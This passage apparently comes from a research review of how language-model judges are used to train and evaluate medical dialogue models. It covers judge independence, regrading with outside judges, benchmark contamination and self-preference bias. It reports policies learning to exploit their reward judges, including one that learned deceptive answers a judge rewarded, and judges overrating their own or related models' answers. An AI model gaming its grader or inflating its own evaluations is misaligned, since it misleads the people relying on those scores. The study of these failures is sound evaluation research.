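The size of the gain is uncertain because small changes in the filter had large effects. For DeepSeek and Gemini, on a sample of 1,000 prompts, the policy scored 31.4 without the filter, 33.0 when the filter removed 5% of answers, and 27.3 when it removed 2%. Removing so few answers seems unlikely to do that much harm, so variation between training runs is a plausible cause. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no judge, RaRE scored 41.2% and the best single-judge policy scored 40.6%, but the difference was not significant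 over five runs each.

### Regrading with an unrelated judge

GPT-4o-mini had helped train the RaRE policy and then graded it, so Liu and colleagues had Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash regrade the saved answers. They also included a policy trained with GPT-4o.

| Training judge or judges | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaRE: DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 36.35 | 35.45 | −0.90 |
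| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged and filtered | 34.68 | 32.18 | −2.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |

RaRE stays first, and its lead over the best single-judge policy hardly changes (2.5 points under GPT-4o-mini and 2.3 under GLM). The order below it is less stable. The policies trained with GPT-4o and DeepSeek score about the same under GPT-4o-mini but are almost 5 points apart under GLM. The GPT-4o policy's 4-point lead over the one trained with Gemini also disappears under GLM.

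The two policies trained only with OpenAI judges lost the most. The policy trained with GPT-4o had the largest drop in the table, even though GPT-4o-mini took no part in its training and so counts as an outside judge for it. This is probably because the two OpenAI models overrate some of the same features, so a policy trained with one can learn to score well with the other. Length alone doesn't explain the drops well, because on the 1,000-prompt sample the DeepSeek-trained policy wrote longer answers than the one trained with GPT-4o-mini (4,260 characters against 3,869) but lost much less under GLM.

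One regrading can't establish that explanation. GLM may give lower scores to a habit that policies learn from training with GPT-4o, and evaluators from other developers might do the same. GLM's scoring may also be similar to DeepSeek's in some ways. Only two policies in the table were trained with OpenAI judges alone. A third, trained with GPT-OSS-120B, would have been a useful test, but it wasn't regraded. The untrained model wasn't regraded either, so the table shows how the scores changed but not how much of each policy's gain remained. A single OpenAI judge in the reward doesn't always lead to a large drop, since RaRE used GPT-4o-mini and lost less than a point. A stronger test would train several policies with judges from each developer and have evaluators from each developer score all of them.

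### When an outside judge becomes an internal grader

In the RaRE experiments, GPT-4o-mini supplied part of the reward, its scores helped to choose the threshold for removing answers, and it graded the final policies. Either of the first two uses is enough to make it an internal grader. GLM could serve as a check because it received the answers only after these choices were final.

Using a judge to choose a checkpoint compromises its independence less than including it in the reward. A choice among 30 checkpoints can carry at most log₂ 30, or about 5 bits, of information about the judge's preferences, whereas a reward affects every update. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint still inflates the reported score. If 30 checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would be about 2 points too high on average.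 Sonnet's peak of 31.2% is the highest of about 30 measurements, so it's probably a little too high as well. The effect should be smaller than with independent errors, because measurements on the same prompts share some of their error.

New prompts remove this luck but not the judge's biases. If Sonnet slightly overrates bulleted answers, it will tend to pick a checkpoint that uses many bullets and then overrate it again on the new prompts. The final test therefore needs both new prompts and a new judge. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, used the training judge and freshly generated questions to choose a checkpoint, and did not use its four reported benchmarks for that choice.

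This gives dropout another advantage over stopping early. A developer who stops training when Sonnet's scores peak has made Sonnet an internal grader, but one who fixes the dropout rate in advance can still use Sonnet for the final test. The advantage disappears if the developer tries several dropout rates and keeps the one Sonnet scores highest.

A developer who trains with one judge and selects with a second therefore needs a third to evaluate the final result, preferably from another model family, as the GPT-4o policy suggests. If the developer changes the training because of the third judge's scores, the next version needs a fourth judge.

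## How separate are the judges and benchmarks in published work on dialogue models?

Published projects separate training from evaluation to very different degrees, and six from 2026 cover much of the range. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) trained a small model to ask for missing information before it answers, and built a benchmark for this skill, AskBench. *MedSonor* (Yu, Chen and Wang, 2026) trained a model to answer medical questions that come with a sound recording, such as a cough. *MedDDC-Eval* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) and *MIND* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to question simulated patients, the first in general medicine and the second in psychiatry. *Health-SCORE* used its rubric method for both training and prompting. The MedPsy models of Vitabile and colleagues are small enough to run on a phone.

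| Project | Reward in training | Evaluation | What the two share | Human part in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskBench | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | The judge and the type of rubric | Public tests supplied the reference answers |
| MedSonor | Two small judges trained on GPT-5.4's verdicts | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's standards and GPT-5.4's rubrics | Six physicians compared answers on 30 cases |
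| MedDDC-Eval | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3 | Developer, pool of records, method of annotation | Medical annotators wrote the reference answers |
| Health-SCORE | A judge applying 29 general criteria | GPT-4.1 | The criteria come from HealthBench | Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics |
| MIND | Mostly the correct diagnosis, with a small term from a judge | The correct diagnosis; DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o for other qualities | Source of the records and the patient simulators | Five reviewers rated 160 cases |
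| MedPsy | The correct exam answer, with a length penalty | Exam answers; HealthBench with three judges | The same tests helped to choose the teacher model | Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics |

### The same judge, or a copy of it

AskBench modifies ordinary test questions in medicine, mathematics, science and general reasoning. The AskMind half removes details that the answer depends on, while the AskOverconfidence half adds a false claim, such as that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion. The tested model must answer within three turns.

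In the evaluation, Qwen3-30B-A3B simulates the user, classifies each message as a question or an answer, and grades the result. The same model supplied the rewards when Qwen2.5-7B was trained. The reward was 1 for a question covering all the missing details, 0.8 for a question about some of them, −0.8 for a question about none of them, and −2 for answering too early. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 61.5% of AskMind questions correctly, up from 33.2%, and recovered every missing detail in 67.9% of dialogues, up from 21.4%.

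Zhao and colleagues had two other judges, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3, rescore 50 dialogues. Any two of the three judges agreed 96% to 98% of the time on whether the final answer was correct. This supports the accuracy results, though the task was easy because each judge could compare the answer with a reference. Agreement was only 60% to 80% on the earlier turns, where a judge has to decide which missing details a question asks about. The gain in recovered details is therefore less certain than the gain in accuracy. The researchers also reran AskMind with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and the trained model still outscored the untrained one, 0.645 to 0.424. Those are composite scores, so they don't show how much of either gain remained.

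The mathematics questions are a more reliable check because a judge's preferences have little influence on whether a numerical answer is right. Accuracy on that part of AskMind rose from 42.2% to 73.0%.

A result on the medical exam MedQA is harder to accept. As graded by the training judge, the model trained on false claims answered 99.2% of the ordinary exam questions correctly, up from 65.3% before training and above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Its score on ordinary mathematics questions fell from 76% to 72% over the same training. The MedQA result needs to be checked against the answer key, which a program could do because the exam is multiple choice. The evaluation also drops questions for which the judge's verdict is unreadable, which could shift the percentage slightly.

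The AskMind-trained model also learned to ask questions when it didn't need to, because every training prompt had something missing or false in it and answering at once was always wrong. This showed up when the model was tested on a different kind of prompt, in IN3, a set of non-medical tasks for AI agents. It asked a question on 94% of the vague tasks, up from 65% before training, but the share of clear tasks it answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5%. A second judge could not have prevented this, because it would have given much the same rewards in training.

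MedSonor took its reward from two judges with 4 billion parameters each and used GPT-5.4 to score the benchmarks, but Yu and colleagues had trained the small judges on GPT-5.4's verdicts. GPT-5.4 also wrote the training dialogues, the reference answers and the rubrics. A policy that learns to score well with a good copy of GPT-5.4 will probably score well with GPT-5.4 too. Liu, Yu and colleagues saw this happen when a policy trained against an imitation of GPT-OSS-120B learned deceptive answers that the original also rewarded.

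Since GPT-5.4 graded all of the following tests, they show what happens when the judge stays the same and the prompts and rubrics change:

| Test | Origin | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVoice-AID | The project's own | 33.4 | 79.0 | 45.6 |
| MedVoice-Dial | The project's own | 32.4 | 52.3 | 19.9 |
| ThReadMed-QA | Public, adapted | 18.0 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| HealthDial | Public, adapted | 44.9 | 50.2 | 5.3 |
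| ACI-Bench | Public, adapted | 20.0 | 22.6 | 2.6 |
| LiveMedBench | Public, read aloud | 25.9 | 28.4 | 2.5 |

MedSonor beats Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash by 23 points on MedVoice-AID and trails it on every other test in the table. Some of this contrast reflects real skill. MedVoice-AID requires the model to interpret recordings such as lung sounds, which the public tests don't, and MedSonor had trained on such tasks. The rest may come from learning what GPT-5.4's rubrics for these tasks usually include, and the results in the table don't show how much each contributed.

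Two further checks used MedVoice-AID prompts without the rubrics. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared pairs of answers to 100 requests, and six physicians did the same for 30. Both ranked MedSonor above six other open models. These results support MedSonor's lead over those models, but not the size of the 45.6-point gain. The physicians agreed on only 59.6% of the comparisons they all judged. A stronger test would use recordings and requests from outside the project.

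### Related judges and borrowed criteria

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Baidu, trained Qwen3-32B to question a simulated patient for up to seven turns. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 for the rewards and the older DeepSeek-V3 for the evaluation. This separation is weak because two versions of a model from one developer are likely to share many tendencies. The design is more careful in separating the quality of the questions from the skill of the final diagnosis.

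A model's diagnosis is an imperfect measure of how well it questioned the patient, because the diagnosis also depends on luck and on the model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a single model, DeepSeek-V3, make the diagnosis from every finished consultation. Replacing each model's own diagnosis with DeepSeek-V3's reversed 18% of the pairwise rankings among eight models on cases from hospital records, and 36% on cases from online consultations.

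The total score combines three parts:

total = 0.5 × diagnosis + 0.4 × questions + 0.1 × efficiency

The second part measures how well the model's questions match those that medical annotators thought it should ask. The third is higher when the useful questions come early. The researchers then had other models read the same consultations:

| Reader | Gain over untrained Qwen3-32B, records | Gain, online cases | Lead over GPT-5.4, records | Lead, online cases |
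|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.4 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

When GPT-5.4 replaces DeepSeek-V3 as the reader, the gain from training largely persists, but the lead over GPT-5.4 does not. On the online cases, that lead is 0.44 points in total. The trained model's leads of 0.2 points on questions and 3.3 on efficiency contribute 0.08 and 0.33 points of this, so almost none of it comes from diagnosis, where the lead was 6.3 points with DeepSeek-V3 as the reader. GPT-5.4 may rate its own consultations too favourably, but DeepSeek-V3 may equally have favoured consultations that a related model had rewarded.

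The swap did not change the rest of the evaluation. DeepSeek-V3 still matched the questions with the annotators' list, and those matches make up 40% of the total. The training and test cases from hospital records also came from one pool and had the same kind of annotation, so part of the gain may come from learning what these annotators consider important.

*Health-SCORE* has a related weakness, because its training criteria come from the benchmark used to test its models. Researchers at the American health company Optum grouped HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data into 29 general principles, one of which is that the answer should not invent clinical information. They trained Qwen3 models with rewards based on these principles, then tested them on held-out HealthBench conversations using the physicians' original rubrics, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

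The policy wasn't trained on the test conversations, but the reward was probably built partly from their rubrics. The health-data part of HealthBench has 477 conversations with about 10.5 criteria each, or roughly 5,000 criteria. Two experts checked 500 assignments of criteria to principles, or 10% of the total, so the total was also about 5,000. The researchers therefore seem to have derived the principles from all 477 conversations, including those they later used for testing. The leak is mild because 29 general principles can't carry much detail about any one conversation, but it means the reward was built to agree with the test.

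The second judge, OpenAI's o3, confirmed the gains for GPT-5, which had received the principles only in its prompt. The check did not include the Qwen3 models, which were trained on a judge's feedback and so had more opportunity to exploit one.

Two other results support the method. On CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with its own criteria for safety and effectiveness, the trained models also did better than those trained with fixed or model-written rubrics, though GPT-4.1 was the judge there too. Their answers also got shorter, averaging 364 tokens compared with 683 before training, so padding doesn't explain the gain.

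### Rewards based on correct answers

The model in MIND interviews a simulated psychiatric patient for up to ten turns and then classifies the case as depression, anxiety, a mixture of the two, or something else. The correct category comes from the patient's record, so neither the main reward nor the main test depends on a language model judge. A judge also rewards good reasoning, but that reward has a weight of 0.01, compared with 5 for the diagnosis.

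That judge may matter more than its weight suggests, because GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group. Suppose that all four attempts at a case reach the right diagnosis and differ only in the reasoning reward, with totals of 5.01, 5.00, 5.00 and 5.00. The first attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if the totals had been 1, 0, 0 and 0. Whenever the attempts are all right or all wrong, the small terms alone determine the update. Removing the reasoning reward lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 65.3%, which is consistent with this effect, although a difference between training runs could account for some of the drop.

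Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge affected the result. They trained one version with DeepSeek-V3.2 judging the reasoning and another with GPT-4o, and in each case the other model scored how well the consultation supported its conclusions. Accuracy was 68.7% and 68.4%, close to the main run. On 200 cases, the two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.71 on the support scores and 0.68 on the reasoning scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These values show that the judges applied the instructions similarly. They don't show that either judge was right, but the accuracy figures hold either way.

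The result might still depend on the patients. Qwen3 models played both the patient and the interviewer, so the interviewer might have learned to draw information out of Qwen3 in particular. Li and colleagues repeated the test with patients played by GLM-4.7 and Llama 3, and the interviewer's lead over DDO, a competing consultation method, stayed between 8.5 and 8.9 points. The lead was 5.2 points on MDD-5k, a public set of psychiatric dialogues where the model reads a finished conversation instead of asking questions. MDD-5k is not wholly external either, because Li and colleagues built their own training dialogues by a similar method and Jianhua Chen is an author of both their paper and the MDD-5k paper.

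MedPsy has the cleanest separation of the six during reinforcement learning. The model answered multiple-choice medical questions, and a program checked the letter. A correct answer with reasoning earned 1, a correct answer without it 0.5, and a wrong answer with reasoning 0.1. No language model graded the answers, so the policy could not learn to exploit a judge at this stage. Vitabile and colleagues then used three judges on HealthBench. The larger MedPsy model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 15.3 points above Google's MedGemma-27B on HealthBench-Hard but only matched it on multiple-choice tests.

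A judge's preferences could still have entered before reinforcement learning, when the MedPsy models learned to imitate about 10 million synthetic examples with answers written by a much larger teacher model. Vitabile and colleagues chose that teacher partly for its HealthBench score, on the same tests they used for the final results. They chose among only three candidates, which leaves little room for lucky selection. The larger concern is that the teacher may have learned habits that judges overrate, which its students would then copy.

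This is worth investigating because, when the researchers applied the full method to a different model with 1.5 billion parameters, its average on multiple-choice tests rose from 28.4 to 52.2, while its HealthBench score rose from 7.0 to 58.0. The model may have learned to write complete, well-organized answers, which would be a real improvement. But copying a high-scoring style would also raise the HealthBench score much more than it raised medical knowledge, and three judges using the same rubric might all reward that style.

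### Baichuan's verifier system

MedPsy's teacher was Baichuan-M3, a 235-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Baichuan. The company built its previous medical model, Baichuan-M2, around what it calls a large verifier system. The technical report *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a patient simulator, based on de-identified medical records, that talks with the policy, and a rubric generator that writes criteria to suit the conversation. The policy's score on those criteria is its reward in a modified form of GRPO.

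Such a system is harder to exploit than a fixed checklist because the criteria change with the case. It is still an internal grader, and any blind spot in the rubric generator will recur across cases. Baichuan therefore needed outside evidence and used HealthBench. It reported that M2, with 32 billion parameters, scored above 32 on HealthBench-Hard, which only GPT-5 had done before. Baichuan did not write the HealthBench rubrics, but it ran the evaluation itself, and the benchmark had been public for months when the report appeared.

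Other groups have since tested M2 for their own purposes, with less impressive results. In MIND's consultations, it chose the right category in 44.7% of cases with one patient simulator and 35.9% with a more difficult one. Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, was right in 47.2% and 37.8%. In MedDDC-Eval, M2's total scores were 42.9 on hospital records and 42.5 on online cases, compared with 43.8 and 45.6 for Qwen3-32B. Much of M2's difficulty there was in the last step, diagnosis. Its own diagnoses scored 16.6 and 14.5, the lowest of the eight models, but DeepSeek-V3's diagnoses from the same conversations scored 32.3 and 33.5.

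These results are compatible with the HealthBench score, because HealthBench tests a single reply and the other two tests cover a whole consultation. But M2's developers used a patient simulator to train it for consultations, which raises the question of whether the skill carries over to other simulators. Here the training gave M2 no visible advantage over a general model. Doctor-R1, whose developers used rewards for both process and outcome to train it to question patients, did no better, coming last on MedDDC-Eval's hospital records with 39.3 and fifth of eight on the online cases with 43.1. Both papers present a competing model, so neither comparison is neutral, and MedDDC-Eval's eight models differ in size.

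The outside evidence is stronger for M3. It was chosen as MedPsy's teacher because of its 6-to-12-point lead over GPT-OSS-120B and Fleming-R1-32B, another medical model. Vitabile and colleagues, who work for a different company, found this lead with all three of their judges, so a quirk of HealthBench's usual judge can't explain M3's high score. M3 led by only about 2 points on multiple-choice tests, so most of its advantage is in the open-ended answers that rubrics assess. Adding more judges with the same rubric can't show whether patients would benefit from that advantage.

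### How independent is a public benchmark?

Baichuan's argument, like many other claims about medical models, depends on HealthBench being external. A benchmark can stop being external if its prompts, rubrics or judge overlap with those used to develop the model.

Public prompts can end up in training data. AskBench, for example, builds its dialogues from tests that have been online for years. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of AskMind questions correctly but recovered all the missing details in only 12.4% of dialogues. In some cases the missing details may not have mattered, or the answer options may have given the answer away. The model may also have recognized the original question and remembered the answer.

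*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by continually collecting new clinical cases from the internet, so that its developers can compare a model's scores on cases from before and after the end of its training data. Most of the 38 models they tested scored lower on the newer cases. Contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test material in training, is a natural explanation.

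Scores could also fall on newer cases because those cases are harder. Comparing models with different cut-off dates would help separate this effect from that of earlier exposure. Suppose that model A's training data ends in December 2024 and model B's in December 2025. From the 2024 cases to the 2025 cases, A's score falls from 36 to 30 and B's from 40 to 38. Both models could have seen the 2024 cases, but only B could have seen those from 2025. If the newer cases are harder to the same degree for both models, the added difficulty explains B's 2-point loss and 2 points of A's 6-point loss. The other 4 points are the benefit A got from earlier exposure.

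Testing on new cases does not ensure that a benchmark's rubrics differ from those used in training. A developer can write training rubrics in the style of a public benchmark without using any of its test prompts, as *Health-SCORE* openly did. Rubrics can also be similar without any copying. Presence criteria dominated both HealthBench and the training rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues, so a policy that learned to include more content would score better on both. A benchmark is a better check on a policy when its rubrics reward qualities that the training rubrics neglected, such as correctness or brevity.

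The judge is the easiest part to change, but keeping the original allows comparison with published scores. *Health-SCORE* and Mahmoud and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 for HealthBench, and Farrow and colleagues kept HealthBench Professional's own judge. However, evaluations by different groups that use the same judge also share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the judge is right. The regrading of the RaRE policies suggested that this problem is greater for policies whose training involved OpenAI's models.

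Replacing the judge can make scores impossible to compare. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge, Zhao and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen2.5-7B a HealthBench score of 52.6. Mahmoud and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 as judge, gave the same model 21.4. The two groups used different samples of conversations, but that can't plausibly explain a 31-point gap, and Qwen3-30B-A3B had already proved lenient in other comparisons. Zhao and colleagues warn that their HealthBench scores aren't comparable with published ones. A developer can get both comparable scores and an independent check by scoring the same saved answers with the benchmark's original judge and with a judge from an organization that had no part in the training.

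## Do judges favour answers from their own model or its relatives?

A judge from an uninvolved organization is the safer choice partly because judges tend to favour their own model's writing style. Researchers call it self-preference when a judge rates its own model's answers higher than other judges do. Self-preference can inflate the score of a model that grades itself, or of a policy trained on a judge's feedback or data if the policy has learned to write like that judge.

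### Eight models rank one another

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in medical answers. The team, mostly at Stanford University, took 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered every question and then judged the answers. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question in random order, without the models' names. It gave each answer 0 to 5 points for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the answers from best to worst without ties. The study covers 13,760 judgements, including those from a second experiment on simulated consultations and some further checks.

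Its main measure is

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model's own judge

Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means that the model's own judge places the answer higher than the others do. In this invented example, model A wrote the answer:

| Judge | A (own) | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank given to A's answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

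The other seven judges' ranks average 4, so the bias is 4 − 2 = +2. All eight judges read the same text, so a good answer alone does not produce a positive bias.

The Answer Rank Bias averaged 1.22 positions and was positive for all eight judges. The table adds two simpler measures. The win rate is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. The score bias compares points on the 0-to-5 scale instead of ranks. The average ranks are calculated from the published figures as 1 + 7 × (1 − w), where w is the share of its seven competitors that a judge beats.

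| Model | Average rank from its own judge | Average rank from the others | Answer Rank Bias | Win rate | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
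| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

Win rates can mislead because they mix a judge's preference with the quality of its model's answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also put Opus first more often than any other model, so its win rate alone doesn't show extreme favouritism. The Qwen judges rarely ranked their own answers first, but they still placed them higher than the rest of the panel did. Comparing the points judges award can also mislead, because a judge that marks harshly overall may still favour its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers fewer points than other judges gave them, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, so it must have given most of those even fewer points.

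Answer Rank Bias also has limits, because it depends on where the other judges place a model's answers. They placed Opus's at about 2.0, so its bias could not have exceeded 1.0. A judge that ranked at random would place every answer at 4.5 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, whose answers the others placed at 7.0, that would produce a bias of +2.5 without any self-preference. Some imprecision in the Qwen judges could therefore explain their small positive values. It can't explain the two large GPT values, because random errors would have lowered Terra's answers in the ranking and left Sol's roughly where the other judges had them.

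The average of 1.22 positions also slightly overstates how far a judge moves its own answer up, because the other judges move their own answers up too, which pushes everyone else's down. If they push the other answers down evenly, this accounts for about an eighth of the 1.22.

These figures don't show that the model's own judge is wrong. A model presumably writes answers that meet the standard it applies as a judge. Only physicians could say whether Sol's standard is worse than that of the seven judges that disagree with it, and the physician review was unfinished when Ansari and colleagues published their results. Each model also wrote only one answer per question, and each judge ranked the answers once. Even so, a gap of three positions is large enough to decide a comparison, and the model in question comes from the developer whose models are the most popular judges in medical benchmarking,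 according to a review that the team cites.

### Consultations, names and length

In the second experiment, the eight models each interviewed a simulated patient in 200 teaching cases. The patient was played by Mistral Small 3.1, from a company with no model in the panel. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, with no clear trend. Qwen3.5-122B fell from first place after two turns to last after eight, as its win rate dropped from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its Answer Rank Bias stayed positive throughout.

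Three further checks used the single answers:

| Change | Questions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Judges rank on overall quality, without the five criteria | 100 | Bias of 1.26, against 1.22 in the main experiment |
| Judges see which model wrote each answer | 200 | Bias falls from 1.24 to 1.15 |
| An answer is twice as long | 620 | Rank improves by 1.31 positions; bias falls by 0.54 |

The first result makes it unlikely that the five criteria caused the preference, though they were general and would constrain a judge less than a HealthBench rubric. The second result means that hiding names is a weak safeguard. The length figures are associations within the existing answers, not experimental results. Greater length also went with better ranks in the consultations, but the bias there rose by 0.24 to 0.33 instead of falling. Length therefore influences judges but does not explain why they favour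 their own model.

### Judges from the same family

Ansari and colleagues included two models from each family, so they could also check whether judges favour related models. On average, the two judges from an answer's own family ranked it 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. That figure includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so the researchers conclude that it can't show whether judges also favour answers from the other model in their family.

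The two published averages do allow a rough estimate. Let a be the number of positions by which a model's own judge favours an answer, compared with the six judges from other families, and let b be the same for the sibling judge. Since the sibling is one of the seven "other" judges in Answer Rank Bias,

a − b/7 = 1.22 and (a + b)/2 = 1.27

This gives about 1.4 for a and 1.2 for b. If siblings had no preference, the family figure would have been about 0.6. On average, then, a sibling seems to favour an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it does. The GPT pair may account for much of this.

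*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether judges favour their relatives, using four older open model families. No judge scored its own text. Judges compared pairs of answers to 194 general prompts, in both orders. Like Answer Rank Bias, the study held the model that wrote the answer fixed and compared judges. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges. The preference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and adjusting for human verdicts on the same pairs did not reduce it.

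They also calculated the more obvious statistic, which holds the judge fixed and compares its support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, Qwen favoured its own family by 16 points and Yi showed no preference. When they instead held the model that wrote the answers fixed and compared judges, both favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The two measures differ because the first mostly reflects how good each family's answers were.

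Judges don't always favour models from their own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same kind of comparison and found that the Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points and the Llama judge by 2.6, but the Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company projects, judges compared answers with reference records. Replacing a GPT judge with Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the order of five systems unchanged, and the GPT judge had, if anything, scored the other family more generously. Having a reference answer probably leaves less room for a judge's own preferences.

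### Self-preference under yes-or-no criteria

Rubrics, with their yes-or-no criteria, should also leave less room. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that each wrote and judged answers. They looked at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

ratio = share of its own failures that a judge credits ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it credits

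A judge that wrongly passes 12% of its own failed answers and 8% of those from unrelated models has a ratio of 1.5. The researchers excluded related models from the denominator and calculated a separate ratio for them.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a unit test, so a program could determine the correct verdict. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 for its own code and 12 for that of its relative GPT-OSS-120B. These ratios overstate the problem, because GPT-5 got 97% of all verdicts right and so made few mistakes about other models' code. A strong model's bugs may also be harder to spot, but the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 when Pombal and colleagues compared only programs of similar difficulty. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were slightly above 1 and only two were clearly above it.

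HealthBench has no exact answers, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges from different families as the reference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54 for its own answers and 1.37 for its relative's, while Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers than with others', at 0.71. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more prone to self-preference than those about accuracy, and so were criteria with negative points.

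The HealthBench scores show less sign of judges favouring their relatives. GPT-5 scored GPT-OSS-120B 1.5 points too low, and GPT-OSS-120B scored GPT-5 2.0 points too low. But a judge can wrongly credit a relative on some criteria and withhold enough deserved points on others to cancel the advantage, so a total score that looks fair doesn't prove that the individual verdicts are fair.

### Preference or difficulty?

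Much of the early evidence comes from a test that can't separate self-preference from ordinary confusion. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) asked models to compare their own news summaries with those by other models and people. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries grew roughly in proportion to their ability to recognize them. This suggested that a judge favours its own text because it recognizes it.

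Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that gave the worse answer to a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, and so may pick its own by guessing. To control for this, they repeated four earlier studies and had each judge also compare the same competing answer with one from a third model that was as weak as the judge's own. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

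Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers to mathematics problems with an average probability of 54.1%, of which 20.0 percentage points remained after subtracting the control. Across all experiments, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In the repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summary test, no self-preference remained, and GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

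A real preference remained in several tests, especially for the larger Qwen models. The criticism also applies less to Ansari and colleagues, who compare different judges on the same answer. Difficult questions would affect their result mainly by making some judges less precise, which matters for the Qwen models but not for the GPT pair.

### Recognition, familiarity and similarity

A judge could favour familiar text without recognizing it as its own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model gives each successive word a high probability. The study used conversations in which people had already chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The judges whose perplexity the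 researchers could measure mostly overrated low-perplexity text, and at equal perplexity they rated their own text much like other text. The researchers couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, the most biased of the eight models, because OpenAI doesn't release the necessary probabilities.

Later results support familiarity as part of the explanation. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges assigned about twice the probability to each word fragment of their relatives' text as to one from another family. Controlling for this difference reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%, though some other shared trait could produce both the predictability and the preference. When Pombal and colleagues compared only text that was very predictable to the judges, self-preference nearly disappeared on HealthBench, with a ratio of 1.03, but remained at 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. Self-preference on LiveCodeBench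 also depended on recognition, with a ratio of 1.88 for programs that judges identified as their own and 0.72 for their other programs.

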